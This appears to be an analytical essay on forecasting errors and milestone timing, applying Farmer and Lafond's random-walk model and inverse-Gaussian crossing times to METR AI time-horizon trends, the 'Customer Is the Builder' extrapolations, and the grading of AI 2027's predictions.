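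Each shock has variance K², so the sum has variance τK². The estimate μ̂ averages m past shocks and has variance K²/m, which multiplying by τ turns into τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the fit window. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of K.

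| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

For solar modules, K was 0.15. For a price forecast 20 years ahead, one standard deviation of error is a factor of 4.5 if the forecast is based on five yearly changes and 2.7 if it is based on sixteen.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They fitted it to five yearly changes at a time and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, since a forecast made in 1980 shares most of its data with one made in 1981. To allow for this, they simulated technologies with the same record lengths, ran the same test on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

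The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond explain this by correlated shocks, where a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With a correlation added, the formula matched the errors at nearly all distances, but they had chosen the correlation's strength to fit those same errors. Some evidence suggested that progress beyond 11 years was slower than forecast.

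They also found that errors shrank as the fit window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as expected if growth rates stay constant. This result favours the longest available window unless there is a specific reason to think that the causes of progress have changed. For METR's time horizons, it favours the doubling time since 2019 over the one since 2024. But the result is an average over many technologies, including DNA sequencing, whose long early record was a poor guide to its later progress.

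### From errors to crossing times

A forecast of when a technology will reach a milestone should include a spread of dates, which the random walk provides. For example, the gap might be a = 4 doublings, with growth of v = 2.8 doublings a year and yearly noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 doubling. This gap is close to the distance from Claude Opus 4.6 to month-long tasks, and the growth rate is close to METR's post-2023 rate. The noise value is illustrative.

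If the walk first reaches the target at time T, then

a = vT + σW

where W is the noise accumulated by then. For a walk that moves continuously and stops at the target, W averages zero and its square averages the same as T. The first fact gives a mean crossing time of a/v. Rearranging, T − a/v = −σW/v, so the variance of T is σ²/v² times the mean of T:

mean = a / v, variance = aσ² / v³

Here the mean is 4/2.8 = 1.43 years and the standard deviation is √(4/2.8³) = 0.43 years. The full distribution is called the inverse Gaussian, with density

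f(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − vt)² / (2σ²t))

It has a longer tail on the late side. The median is 1.37 years, and 80% of crossings come between 0.9 and 2.0 years.

First reaching a target is slightly different from being above it on a given date. After one year, the walk has a 14% chance of having crossed the target but only a 12% chance of being above it, because some walks cross and then cross back, as the price of electric-car batteries did at $100. Forecasters should specify which event they are predicting.

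So far the growth rate and the target have been exact. Now suppose the forecaster estimated the growth rate from three yearly changes, which gives it a standard error of 1/√3 = 0.58 doublings a year. Suppose also that nobody has settled whether "a month of work" means a month for a contractor or for a maintainer who works five times as fast, and that the target is equally likely to be 4 or 6.3 doublings away.

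| What is uncertain | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly noise | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Noise and growth rate | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Noise, growth rate and target | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |

For this short gap, the ambiguous target widens the range more than the uncertain growth rate does. The growth rate matters relatively more for longer gaps, because the spread it causes grows in proportion to the gap, while the spread from noise grows with the gap's square root. The two spreads are about equal at a gap of three years, or 8.4 doublings, which is also the length of the fit window.

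If the growth rate might be zero or negative, some walks never reach the target and the mean crossing time doesn't exist. Percentiles still exist and are safer to report.

One doubling of noise may be too little. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log points. At 2.8 doublings a year, that relationship gives noise of 2.2 doublings, which raises the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.9 years if the growth rate and target are fixed. This extrapolates well beyond the data, since the fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, improved less than half as quickly.

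### "The Customer Is the Builder"

In *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu extrapolated trends to estimate when organisations might build their own software instead of buying it. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons for leading models and read off when each line reaches a given task length. Dates in the table that include a month are theirs, and the others follow from the spacing between their dates.

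| Task length | 50% success, fit since 2023 | 50%, since 2019 | 80%, since 2023 | 80%, since 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workday (8 hours) | early 2026 | late 2026 | early 2027 | early 2028 |
| Workweek (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Workmonth (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Workyear (2,000 hours) | late 2028 | mid- to late 2030 | January 2030 | August 2032 |

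A forecast that starts from Opus 4.6's measured 12 hours gives June 2027 for month-long tasks at 50% success, three months before the date in the table. The post-2023 trend line was at only about eight hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and going from eight hours to 12 (0.6 doublings) takes two and a half months on that trend. Farmer and Lafond's method also starts from the latest reading, whereas the earlier hindcasts used the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond's result favours the latest reading, but they used recorded costs. A single model's horizon is a much noisier measurement, and a random-walk forecast treats measurement error as real progress.

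Malo and colleagues give an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for the September 2027 date. The interval covers the middle 90% of the dates from a bootstrap over models, so it reflects which models happen to be in the data. They note that it leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of fit window, and starting the fit in 2019 gives a date nine months after the interval ends. The interval also doesn't allow for shocks that accumulate after the last model, which account for most of the spread in the random-walk example.

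They then tested an earlier trend by fitting a line to leading models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing its predictions with the eight leading models measured since. All eight had longer 50%-success horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the rate they found for the whole period since 2023.

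Once growth has steepened, every later model lies above the old trend line, so the eight misses in the same direction are closer to one observation than eight. The test also isn't a strict hindcast, because it uses horizons from METR's January 2026 suite, which wasn't available at the end of 2024. Still, anyone relying on that trend would have forecast dates that were too late. Malo and colleagues conclude that the trend understated later progress, but warn that this doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

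### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains dated predictions for many quantities besides its main milestone, so the AI Futures Project could start scoring it long before 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a *pace* for each quantity, where 1 means it moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. It puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

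A forecast can miss a date by only a few months and still be badly wrong about pace. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the valuation would reach $500 billion in June, but it got there in October. The prediction was four months late, and the rise took six months instead of two.

If progress continues at a constant fraction p of the predicted pace, an event predicted for N months after publication happens after N/p months. The delay is N × (1/p − 1), which grows with N. AI 2027 has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the start of that period moves from 21 months after publication to 32, a delay of 11 months, and the end moves from 33 months to 51, a delay of 18. This gives the grading's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth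 in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The estimated pace also depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than measures of capability. Using 84% instead of 58% makes the 2027 events start 11 months earlier, in May 2027 rather than April 2028.

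The choice of reference trajectory can matter just as much. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original timelines model. The same growth was 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. That is 88% of the predicted score but only 19% of the predicted gain. The gain is the fairer measure of pace because the score was already 72% at the time of the prediction.

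A wrong starting level causes more trouble. The worst scores were for research uplift. Commenting on the grading, AI Futures Project explained that its original figure for early 2025 was too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as that original figure. A comment on Second Thoughts likewise attributes the low score mostly to a changed view of the level, not the rate. Suppose someone believes that uplift is 1.3 and predicts 1.6 in a year, when it is really 1.1 and rises to 1.3. Uplift has then made no progress from the believed start, but two-thirds of the predicted gain from the true one.

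*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. But the new grade covers a different set of predictions, because the group removed the old ones about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, and about late-2025 computing power. The rise from 65% therefore reflects both faster progress and the change in predictions.

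A forecast date can't be scored until the milestone arrives or the date passes, and a single date can't show whether a forecast with a wide range was well calibrated. A scorer also needs to know whose forecast the date was. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. If none exists by the end of March 2027, the scenario's date will have been wrong without Lifland's forecast being wrong.

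### Which technologies get into the database

The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues cover every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data in a single unit. People tend to keep such records for products that sell. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

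Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The restriction makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they based it on each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts then "predicted". A forecaster in 1980 couldn't have known which technologies would still count as improving decades later. Leaving out those whose progress stopped or reversed makes trends look more durable than they were.

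They repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 and got much the same pattern of errors. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of technologies, but it can't measure the effect of leaving out the 13 that are missing from every half. A stricter test would select the technologies that had improved up to each past date and follow all of them forward.

Even that would test only certain kinds of target. In these hindcasts, costs fall slightly further, to levels researchers can still measure, and reaching those levels doesn't alter the trend. Month-long tasks are longer than any METR has tested, so forecasters can't yet check the measurement at that length, let alone the predicted date. Unlike any milestone for the 53 technologies, an automated coder would also change the rate of AI research, and therefore the trend used to predict its arrival.

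Accuracy on intermediate measures, such as benchmark scores, doesn't show that a forecast of the final milestone is accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect fast gains and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. Two forecasters could therefore predict every 2025 benchmark score equally well and disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

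Malo and colleagues describe an open-source project that used AI agents to produce 12 office and creative applications, with 2.6 million lines of code, in 12 days of public development. By the project's estimates, the median application was half ready for real work. Testing forecasts of task length or code output against past data would not have tested predictions of how long it takes to make the applications fully ready.

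Good predictions of some inputs can also hide a bad one. A comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's earlier forecast. The forecast did well on spending and the price of computation, but it assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. It traces the error to a study of AlexNet, an older image-recognition system whose performance was by then easy to match. A thousandfold gain from algorithms takes 26 years at 30% a year and a little over six at 200%. Testing the 30% rate on more AlexNet data would not have exposed the mistake, because the rate was wrong for the harder systems the forecast was about.

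There is also very little past data for testing forecasts of AI time horizons. METR's series covers about seven years. If each forecast is fitted to three years of data and extends 1.4 years ahead, the series allows about three forecasts whose test periods don't overlap.
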